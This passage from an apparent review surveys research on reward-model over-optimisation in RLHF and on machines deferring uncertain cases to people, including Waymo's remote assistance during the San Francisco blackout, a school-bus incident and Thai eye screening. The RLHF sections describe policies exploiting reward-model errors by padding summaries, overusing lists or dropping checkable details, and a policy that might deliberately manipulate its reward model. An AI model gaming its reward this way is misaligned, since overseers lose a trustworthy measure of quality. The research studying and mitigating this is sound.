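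Independent noise that is bell-shaped or stays within a small range would reduce the improvement but not cause the fall, as in Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled pairs, a reward model may favour length even where extra length no longer helps.

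The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not solve the problem. At any given KL divergence, the judge's score was about the same with or without the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

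If researchers divided a run into k equal stages and used fresh labels to train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. This fits the better results that Ibarz and colleagues got in Atari games by collecting labels throughout training. However, Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

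A stand-in judge makes such experiments affordable, but its preferences are correct by definition, so the experiments leave out the mistakes human labellers sometimes make when they prefer a reply that only looks good. Reward models may also resemble one another more than they resemble people. If the judge and a small model both overrate confident language, the results will show confident language as higher quality. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately, which their 2022 models could not do.

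### A default score for unfamiliar questions

A reward model can also fail on an ordinary-looking reply if judging it requires a fact the model never learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how reward models score such replies. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model, Llama 2 7B, did badly on it after seeing a few examples of the task. For trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers from the model and counted the wrong ones.

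They trained reward models to give right answers a score of 1 and wrong answers a score of 0, using two mixes of examples. In both mixes, half the answers to familiar questions were right. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all right in the first mix and all wrong in the second.

On familiar test questions, both reward models separated right answers from wrong ones. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's scores moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether the answers were right or wrong. Each model defaulted to the score paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data.

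This default is the best guess a reward model can make when it lacks the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model can still reduce its loss by learning how often unfamiliar answers are right. If 70% of the unfamiliar answers in the training data were right, the best guess for all of them would be 0.7. The image networks described earlier, which had no pretraining, drifted towards the best constant guess for their whole training set. The language models' default depended only on the unfamiliar examples, which suggests that pretraining had given them some way to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

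The same principle can teach a policy to reject questions. Kang and colleagues trained one policy with a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong answer and −3 for abstaining. They trained another with the same rewards for answers but 0 for abstaining. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the first policy increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

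People would have to check every claim in longer texts, so the researchers trained reward models to do this instead. They argue that scoring a false claim too high is more harmful than scoring a true claim too low, because the first error trains the policy to write more falsehoods. They therefore built a reward model they call *conservative*, which scores unfamiliar claims low by default.

The standard and conservative reward models differed in where their training replies came from. The standard model's replies came from GPT-3.5, another language model. Some contained true claims that Llama 2 had never learned, so some unfamiliar content received high scores. The conservative model's replies came from Llama 2 itself. On unfamiliar topics, these replies were mostly wrong, so those examples mainly received low scores. An automatic fact-checking program scored both sets of replies, giving 2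 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one.

| Training | Share of true facts, biographies | Share of true facts, film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two policies trained by reinforcement learning wrote about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from leaving out false ones. In the plots, a 0.54 share of true facts means about 8.5 false facts for every 10 true ones, and a share of 0.80 means 2.5. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a 1950s puppet show, the model with plain fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described a series of short films with puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

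This is strong evidence that the choice of training replies matters, but giving unfamiliar replies a low score by default is not the same as rejecting them. The reward model gives an obscure true claim the same low score as an invented one. That works for facts, because a model's guesses about obscure topics are usually wrong. But it could work badly for matters of taste, where an unfamiliar kind of reply might be better than anything in the training data.

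### Reward models that agree until training begins

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether comparing several reward models would reveal unfamiliar replies. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, the models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

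The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples from the same source as the training data. At the largest size, they agreed with people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Tests on familiar data therefore could not have shown which of them would be safest to optimise.

The reward models disagreed much more about the best replies. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. A reply chosen by one reward model got a much lower score from models with different pretraining than from the model that chose it. Models with the same pretraining as the model that chose it gave the reply higher scores, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. This gap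 did not disappear as the models got larger.

As reinforcement learning continued, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The labels had determined how to rank ordinary summaries but left much undecided about the new ones the policy produced.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the models into ensembles of five, which required comparable scores. Preference labels determine only the differences between a model's scores, so two models that fit the labels equally well can differ by a constant. If one model scores two replies 1 and 0 while another scores them 10 and 11, taking the lower score for each reply just gives the first model's scores. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

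One experiment used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries of Reddit posts, then compared the winners with ordinary summaries from the starting policy. A larger reward model scored the winners higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked them, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning picked them, and 90% when the members also differed in pretraining. Ensembles of the last kind therefore lost about a third fewer comparisons than a single model. This is a real improvement, but it requires pretraining five language models.

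### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all their members made. In the assistant task, about 8% of the replies in the labelled data were lists, and people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

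Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble may all extend a weak pattern in the same way on inputs far from the labelled data, as the three networks did when they judged the robot's distance from its owner.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In one experiment, they added errors to 25% of the labels and ran reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps. With an ensemble, performance stayed close to its best level, and they concluded that training did not need to be stopped early.

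The different labels may explain much of the conflict. Coste and colleagues used artificial labels, while two of Eisenstein and colleagues' tasks used real human preferences. Random mistakes in artificial labels do not consistently favour long summaries, but human labels can slightly favour length, and every reward model then exaggerates that preference. The human data also showed more over-optimisation when a second judge that had not learned from those labels evaluated the policies. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide for real training.

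*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that explains both the benefit of ensembles and its limit. When an ensemble averages n reward models that differ randomly because of how they were trained, the resulting policy performs more like one trained on the procedure's average reward model as n grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble is therefore nearly ideal if that average equals the true reward, but adding more models does not remove a bias in the training procedure.

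For example, suppose every reward model overrates lists by 1 point and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the shared 1-point error remains.

The theorem gives little idea of how large an ensemble needs to be. In the worst case, the constant in front of 1/√n contains the factor exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the highest possible score. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, this factor is about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles in experiments.

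They also derived a way to check a reward model before training a policy on it. The method samples replies from the starting policy and weights each one by exp(score/λ), which is how ideal training would change its probability. The true gain from training is the weighted average of the true rewards minus their ordinary average. Suppose a reward model scores three equally likely replies 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. With λ = 1, training would lower the average true reward from −0.67 to −1.75.

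In their experiments, this kind of estimate usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 replies per prompt, a number that is impractical for people to label but feasible for a stand-in judge. The estimate is least reliable when the penalty is weak, because a few replies with very high scores then determine the result. It also misses errors on replies too rare to appear in the sample.

### Lowering the score when the reward model is uncertain

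Instead of averaging an ensemble's scores, researchers can subtract something when its members disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that several such rules are versions of one formula. They replace the single score r with a distribution of possible scores and use

cautious score = −λ × log(average of exp(−r/λ)).

This approaches the mean of the distribution as λ grows, and the lowest score any member gives as λ approaches 0. If the distribution is normal, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

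If four members of an ensemble score a reply 3 and the fifth scores it −2, the mean is 2 and the estimated variance is 5.

| λ | Cautious score | Mean − variance/2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −23.00 |

If all five members give a second reply a score of 1, the simple average ranks the first reply higher, and so does the cautious score with λ = 5. With λ = 1 or less, the cautious score ranks the second reply higher. The shortcut in the last column works well when λ is large, but at λ = 0.5 and 0.1 it gives scores lower than any member's.

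The formula assumes that an adversary chooses the true score, within limits that depend on λ. Hahami and colleagues also used a standard Bayesian argument to derive a version without the adversary, in which the sign changes and an uncertain reply receives a bonus of variance/2λ. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that caution is right. The case for caution depends on evidence, such as that from Kang and colleagues, that overrated replies do more damage than underrated ones.

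Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members and a bell-shaped distribution, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. By the same formula, reducing this to 20% would take 51 members. They report no experiments. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the standard deviation from the average rarely made much difference, and plain averaging was usually the best method or close to it.

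One reason may be that disagreement is not always related to quality. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared a measure of disagreement between two reward models with the scores of a stand-in judge in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary replies, so disagreement was almost no guide to quality, but it was −0.70 on unusual replies, where those with more disagreement were generally much worse.

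Subtracting a little for every disagreement therefore adds noise to the scores of ordinary replies. It might work better to ignore ordinary disagreement and reject a reply only when disagreement passes a threshold. However, these correlations do not show whether disagreement is a good basis for rejection. A reward model can be quite wrong about a good reply, and rejection should depend on how wrong the score is likely to be, whatever the reply's quality.

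### Prediction intervals and a changing policy

An interval around a reward model's score can estimate the score's error directly, without an ensemble. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to output many quantiles of the likely score, and used the median as the score. They then applied conformal prediction to held-out labelled replies to set the width of an interval around the median, so that the interval should contain the true score 90% of the time.

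They tested whether narrow intervals identify accurate scores. For each method, they kept the half of the test replies with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured the mean squared error on that half. For a baseline without uncertainty estimates, they kept a random half.

| Dataset | Random half | Ordinary ensemble | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
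| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

Their method had the lowest error on all three datasets. Part of the improvement comes from keeping replies whose scores vary less and are therefore easier to predict. The figures they report for UltraFeedback imply that the true scores had a variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.9 in the half their method kept. Even so, the method explained 79% of the variance in the half it kept, compared with 56% for the baseline.

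Pan and colleagues also propose a way to use the intervals during training. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each prompt and adjusts the policy according to each reply's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In their example, the prompt asks for a brief tip. A good reply scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so the good reply's advantage is −0.15 and the bad one's is 1.66.

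Their remedy subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance and calls the rest the signal variance. It then multiplies each advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that reply),

where a wide interval means a large noise variance. The advantage itself now uses the signal's standard deviation. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the bad reply and 1 for each of the other three. The bad reply's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the good reply's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the inflated average of 9 hasn't changed. Training would still favour the bad reply, though much less strongly.

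*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* claims in its abstract to reduce exploitation of the reward model, but its experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts scores in fixed datasets. Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of policy training for future work. They acknowledge that a severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable, because the 90% guarantee requires new replies to resemble the held-out ones.

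The rise in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed could make a reward model's intervals less reliable. Suppose the intervals contain the true score for 90% of all labelled replies but for only 60% of lists. If 8% of the labelled replies are lists, the rate for the others is about 93%. Once half the policy's replies are lists, the overall rate falls to about 76%, and the calibration data would not show this drop.

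Reweighting the held-out replies could in principle restore the guarantee. This is easier for language models than for game-playing agents, because both the old and the new policy assign an exact probability to every reply, so the ratio between them is known if the held-out replies came from the old policy. But the ratios can be very large. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical reply from the new policy is about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the old one, so a few thousand held-out replies would probably contain almost nothing like what the new policy writes. Intervals are most trustworthy after small changes to the policy, or when people regularly label new replies and recalibrate.

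### More comparisons and larger models

Larger datasets help, but the returns diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured what happens beyond that point. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the stand-in judge and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they had the small models select the best of up to 8,192 replies and recorded the highest true gain at any number of replies.

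This peak grew roughly linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula using log M explained 99.0%, almost as much, so the exact form is uncertain for that model. For the two larger models, the square root fitted significantly better.

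Under either formula, the gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, an increase of 40% for 500 times as many labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Asghari and colleagues project that a better method could make 1 million labels as useful as 1 billion, which under the same assumption would increase the gain by about 22%.

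Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a simplified problem. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of σ and the policy may have a KL divergence of at most K, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. More labels therefore justify a larger KL divergence, but only slightly. With p = 1, the two terms are equal at a K of about 7 for 600 comparisons and 13 for 300,000. Beyond that point, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit.

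The proof assumes that each reply's reward is independent of every other's. Comparing two replies then gives no information about a third that nobody has compared, so a reward model cannot extend its labels to new replies. Real reward models must be able to do this to some extent, since they improved on prompts that were missing from their training data, yet the growth rate still fits surprisingly well. The experiment used neither human labels nor a trained policy, and every reply came from the same starting model, so it provides little evidence about replies of a new kind.

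Larger reward models also help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the damage from over-optimisation fell smoothly as reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of reward models with different pretraining, the true score fell only with the smallest models. But individual models still disagreed at every size they tried, and an ensemble of 770-million-parameter models still led to lists and long summaries. These models are small by 2026 standards, so they are weak evidence of how the largest reward models behave.

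### Judges that use words, and when to consult them

A language model can also compare replies in words, without being trained on preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as a second judge, asking it to compare each optimised reply with one from the starting policy. Their prompt came from earlier work by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues. In that earlier version, the model writes a one-sentence comparison before giving its verdict. To reduce the effect of reply order, Eisenstein and colleagues presented each pair both ways round, sampled eight verdicts for each order and took the majority.

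PaLM 2 revealed more over-optimisation than the large reward model trained on the same labels as the smaller ones. It judged the policies less favourably as they moved further from their starting point. This suggests that a judge with different training can detect errors that reward models share. It does not show that writing a comparison helped, because PaLM 2 also differed from the reward models in size and training data.

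Judges that reason in words can still be unreliable on unexpected kinds of replies. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that language models asked to check answers against a known solution often accepted replies that contained no answer.

A judge that writes is also slower than a reward model that outputs one number, which is a reason to consult it only on difficult cases. Hahami and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues that does this by sending cases to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain. People could replace the stronger model, but they would need a lot of time. A run with 10,000 prompts and 64 replies to each produces 640,000 replies, and reviewing 5% of them at five minutes each would take about 2,700 hours.

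Sending only uncertain cases to the better judge also misses the errors that all the reward models share. If every model in an ensemble confidently overrates lists, the judge will never see a list. A person could find this error with less effort by reading a small random sample of the policy's replies. In 200 replies from the policy that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for the assistant task, they would see about 100 lists, compared with about 16 in 200 replies from the labelled data.

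## What happens when working machines hand unfamiliar cases to people

A person can review a language model's doubtful replies days later, but a robot or a car has to do something while it waits for an answer.

### Robots that stop and ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presented KnowNo, an early system that lets a robot ask for help. A language model proposes several next steps, and conformal prediction narrows them down. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person.

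Suppose someone says "bring me the cup" in a kitchen with a red cup and a blue one, and the method keeps every option with a probability above 0.2. If the language model gives the cups probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35, the method keeps both and the robot asks which one to bring. At 0.9 and 0.08, it keeps only one, so the robot doesn't ask. The instruction is ambiguous even though nothing in the kitchen is unfamiliar, and labels from other kitchens would not show which cup this person wants. In an unfamiliar scene, the model might give a wrong step a probability of 0.95, and the robot would then go ahead without asking.

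Newer systems monitor the robot while it moves. *INSIGHT* (2025) used recordings of a robot arm in a toy kitchen, in familiar and changed scenes, and added simulated unfamiliar ones. Labels identified single steps or whole attempts in which the robot did badly and should have asked for help. A help trigger trained this way is itself a feedback network, so it has the same shortage of labels. Labeling a 200-step attempt step by step takes 200 labels. Labeling the attempt as a whole takes only one, but that label doesn't show when the robot should have asked for help.

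*ActProbe* (2026) tested a failure detector on a humanoid robot that had to put a yellow pear or a milk carton into a dish. None of these objects had appeared in the runs used to develop the policy and the detector. The researchers used those earlier runs to set the detector's threshold at a nominal error rate of 15%. Conformal prediction cannot guarantee that rate once the objects change. The researchers also applied the detector only after the trials, so nobody had to answer a call for help. Each task had only 12 trials. Even if all 24 attempts had failed and the detector had caught every failure, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level.

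In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures and call a shared human operator. Running several robots at once produced more than twice as many human corrections as running one for the same time, and success in new scenes rose over three 20-minute rounds. The researchers treated a busier operator as a sign of efficiency. That makes sense when the aim is to collect labels and a waiting robot does no harm, but on a public road a fully occupied operator leaves cars standing still.

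A robot can also try to recover without a person. The method in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) pauses the robot when its camera image looks abnormal, then moves it slightly, then returns it to a state that a trained model classifies as safe. This raised success rates in reaching for a door handle and placing an object, including when people deliberately interfered. The robot does not have to wait for an operator, but the method collects no human judgement of the new situation.

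### How a Waymo car consults remote staff

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses human help on a much larger scale. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car can send a question to a remote worker, who sees live video and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. For example, if traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, the question may be which lane they close. The worker can answer, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path. The car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice or resolve the situation before an answer arrives.

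Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 vehicles. It gives the median connection delay as 150 milliseconds to the company's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. These delays do not include any time a car spends waiting for a free worker.

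The staffing ratio also means little unless we know how often the cars request human help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office into seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles, reports that all seven refused to disclose this figure.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited at the intersection for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

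Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator a timeline of the day. The city's emergency and transport agencies added their own records in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects some of the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car | SFMTA |
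| about 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports | SFMTA |

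Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, meaning the car could not proceed unaided for at least two minutes. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's figure counts stops, nearly two per car on average, but SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled cars.

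The count of stops probably overstates the problem with dark signals, since it includes delays caused by congestion and by other drivers. Waymo also points out that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The city's records probably understate the disruption, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The records list 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold.

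The surge in requests explains much of this, but not all. Firefighters had to move the car at the substation more than two and a half hours before the surge began, at a time when, by Waymo's account, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals.

These cars usually recognised a dark traffic light and had a rule for it, so it was not an unfamiliar input in the sense used so far. Many of the questions came from a cautious policy of checking, and Waymo had not prepared for so many checks at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, made a similar distinction in Fortune (2025), calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

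It is much harder to say what the checks prevented. People could see and photograph a car stuck at an intersection, but a car that wrongly took another driver's turn without crashing would have left little trace among 7,000 crossings. There was also no comparison group of similar cars driving through the blackout without the checks. The records therefore show that the rule held up cars that evening, but not whether the cars would have driven safely without it.

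### Why questions that arrive together overwhelm the staff

Suppose ten remote workers answer questions from cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 300 questions arrive at random times over an hour, two or three workers are busy on average, and fewer than one car in 3,000 has to wait for a free worker. If all 300 arrive at once, the last car gets its answer after 15 minutes.

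To answer all 300 within two minutes, the company would need 75 workers, and nearly all of them would be idle in an ordinary hour. Companies usually set staffing levels by assuming that cars need help independently of one another, so the requests are spread out over time. That assumption fails in a blackout, when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason.

The real staff was larger, but so was the number of cars. If all 829 cars had asked at once, and 70 workers had answered at 30 seconds each with no questions from other cities, the last answer would have taken about six minutes. About 550 cars would have waited more than two minutes, long enough for a stoppage. A car that got its answer could then have met another dark signal a block later and asked again. (The 30 seconds is invented, and 70 is the staffing for February, not for the night of the blackout.)

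Cars can also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society commented on pictures of robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. If three cars are stuck in a row, answering the third car's request for help first frees none of them. A system that treats each car as independent has no basis for putting the front car first.

This changes the calculation behind Chow's rule, which treats the loss from a rejection as a fixed number c. During the blackout, each additional question made the other cars wait longer. If asking is worth a 30-second wait whenever the chance of error is above 1%, and the loss grows in proportion to the wait, then asking is worth a 15-minute wait only when the chance of error is above 30%. A car with a 29% chance of error would then cross the intersection without asking, which is too dangerous, so the sensible response to a long queue is a safe third option,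 such as parking at the side of the road.

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its trucks have such an option. If no remote specialist responds, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a better default than waiting in an intersection, but the truck needs somewhere to pull over, which is harder to find in a gridlocked city.

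### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo responded to the blackout partly by reducing the number of requests its cars send to people. It can now mark a whole area as having no power, which gives every car there more context and less need to confirm each dark signal. One human judgement about an area can then replace hundreds about single intersections. This is a sensible way to extend a scarce label, and it removes the main cause of the queue. But one mistake can now affect many cars, for example if the lights in part of the area come back on and the marking stays in place.

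Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. A hundred similar questions in a few minutes are good evidence that conditions have changed, while a single question is weak evidence. The Rejectron algorithm similarly relies on having a batch of new inputs. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that they could not say how many people the company had added.

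California's new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026), deal with the consequences for emergency services. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles out of it. They must also report more data on vehicles that become immobilised. A company could staff its phone line well enough to meet the 30-second limit and still leave its cars waiting for answers, so the rule on emergency zones may matter more during a blackout.

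A marking for power cuts does not help with other kinds of trouble. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams. Floods are a better example of unfamiliar input than dark signals, because the depth of the water may be hard to judge from a camera. But stopping at deep water can also be the right decision about a familiar danger, and the traffic jams alone do not show whether the cars recognized the danger or met something unfamiliar. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep meeting situations they have no set response for.

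### When the person gives the wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got a wrong answer from a remote worker, which more staff would not have prevented. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car, with no one inside, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

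The weather was clear and the scene well lit, so poor visibility does not obviously explain the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, which suggests that people are not a perfect standard on this task. The theory of mentor queries assumes that the mentor's answers are safe to follow, and Chow's rule counts only the penalty for asking. If the car would have been right 97% of the time and remote workers were right 95% of the time, asking would make its decisions less accurate as well as slower.

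Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One case cannot show how often vehicles follow such advice, but the objection is strong. A car refers a case to a worker when its software is uncertain, which is when it is least able to detect a wrong answer. It could reduce the risk by sending the case to a second worker when one possible error would do far more harm than the other. For example, waiting another minute behind a school bus does little harm, while passing it could kill a child.

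Investigators could reconstruct this case because the bus had cameras that film passing vehicles. The Austin school district had already reported other Waymo cars passing its buses, and Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Few other things a car might misjudge carry cameras, so such errors are probably easier to find around school buses than elsewhere.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

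When a medical screening system rejects a case, the patient may have to travel to a hospital. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Thailand had about 1,500 eye doctors for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, and only 200 of them specialised in the retina. Google developed a network that grades photographs of the retina so that nurses could screen patients without waiting for a specialist.

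An earlier test of the network, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. The test could therefore measure how well the network graded clear photographs, but not how many photographs it would reject in a working clinic.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The system refused to grade about a fifth of the images. Many clinics took the images in rooms they could not darken properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the images came out dim or blurred.

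Nurses were frustrated when the system refused a picture that they could read themselves, and they spent time retaking it. Under the study's original rules, patients whose images remained ungradable had to see an eye specialist, even when a nurse saw no sign of disease. This could mean a long trip and a lost day of work. If each patient has one photograph per eye, refusing a fifth of the images affects from 20% of patients, if both photographs always fail together, to 36%, if they fail independently.

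These refusals came mostly from poor input quality, and a strict standard made the problem worse. When a photograph is too dim to show signs of disease, a darker room or a second photograph would help, but labelling thousands more dim photographs would not, even if they are unlike the training images. Where a nurse could read the picture, the standard may have been too cautious, and a lower threshold might have avoided a referral at the risk of missing some disease.

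Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how the researchers stopped sending every patient with an ungradable image to a hospital and instead had eye specialists review those images together with the patients' medical records. The same number of refusals then caused fewer unnecessary journeys, but the reviews took more of the specialists' time.

Fieldwork like this makes false rejections easy to find, because a nurse knows at once that the system has refused a readable picture. Interviews with nurses would not reveal cases where the system accepts a picture and misses the disease. In those cases the patient goes home reassured, and perhaps nobody learns of the error until the patient's sight gets worse.

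A later trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, was better able to catch these errors because retina specialists also read every image. It included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened sight, the network's accuracy was 94.7%, so it was wrong for about one patient in 19. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for ungradable images, signs of disease or poor eyesight. Because this figure combines all three reasons, it does not show whether refusals had become rarer. The trial had no comparison group of clinics working without the network, so it cannot show whether screening with it helped more patients get treatment in time.

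Having specialists read every image is hard to sustain. If every Thai patient with diabetes had one screening a year and each reading took a minute, the work would take each of the 200 retina specialists about nine working weeks. If the network refused a fifth of the images and specialists read only those, it would take each of them less than two weeks, but they would miss every error the network made on the rest.
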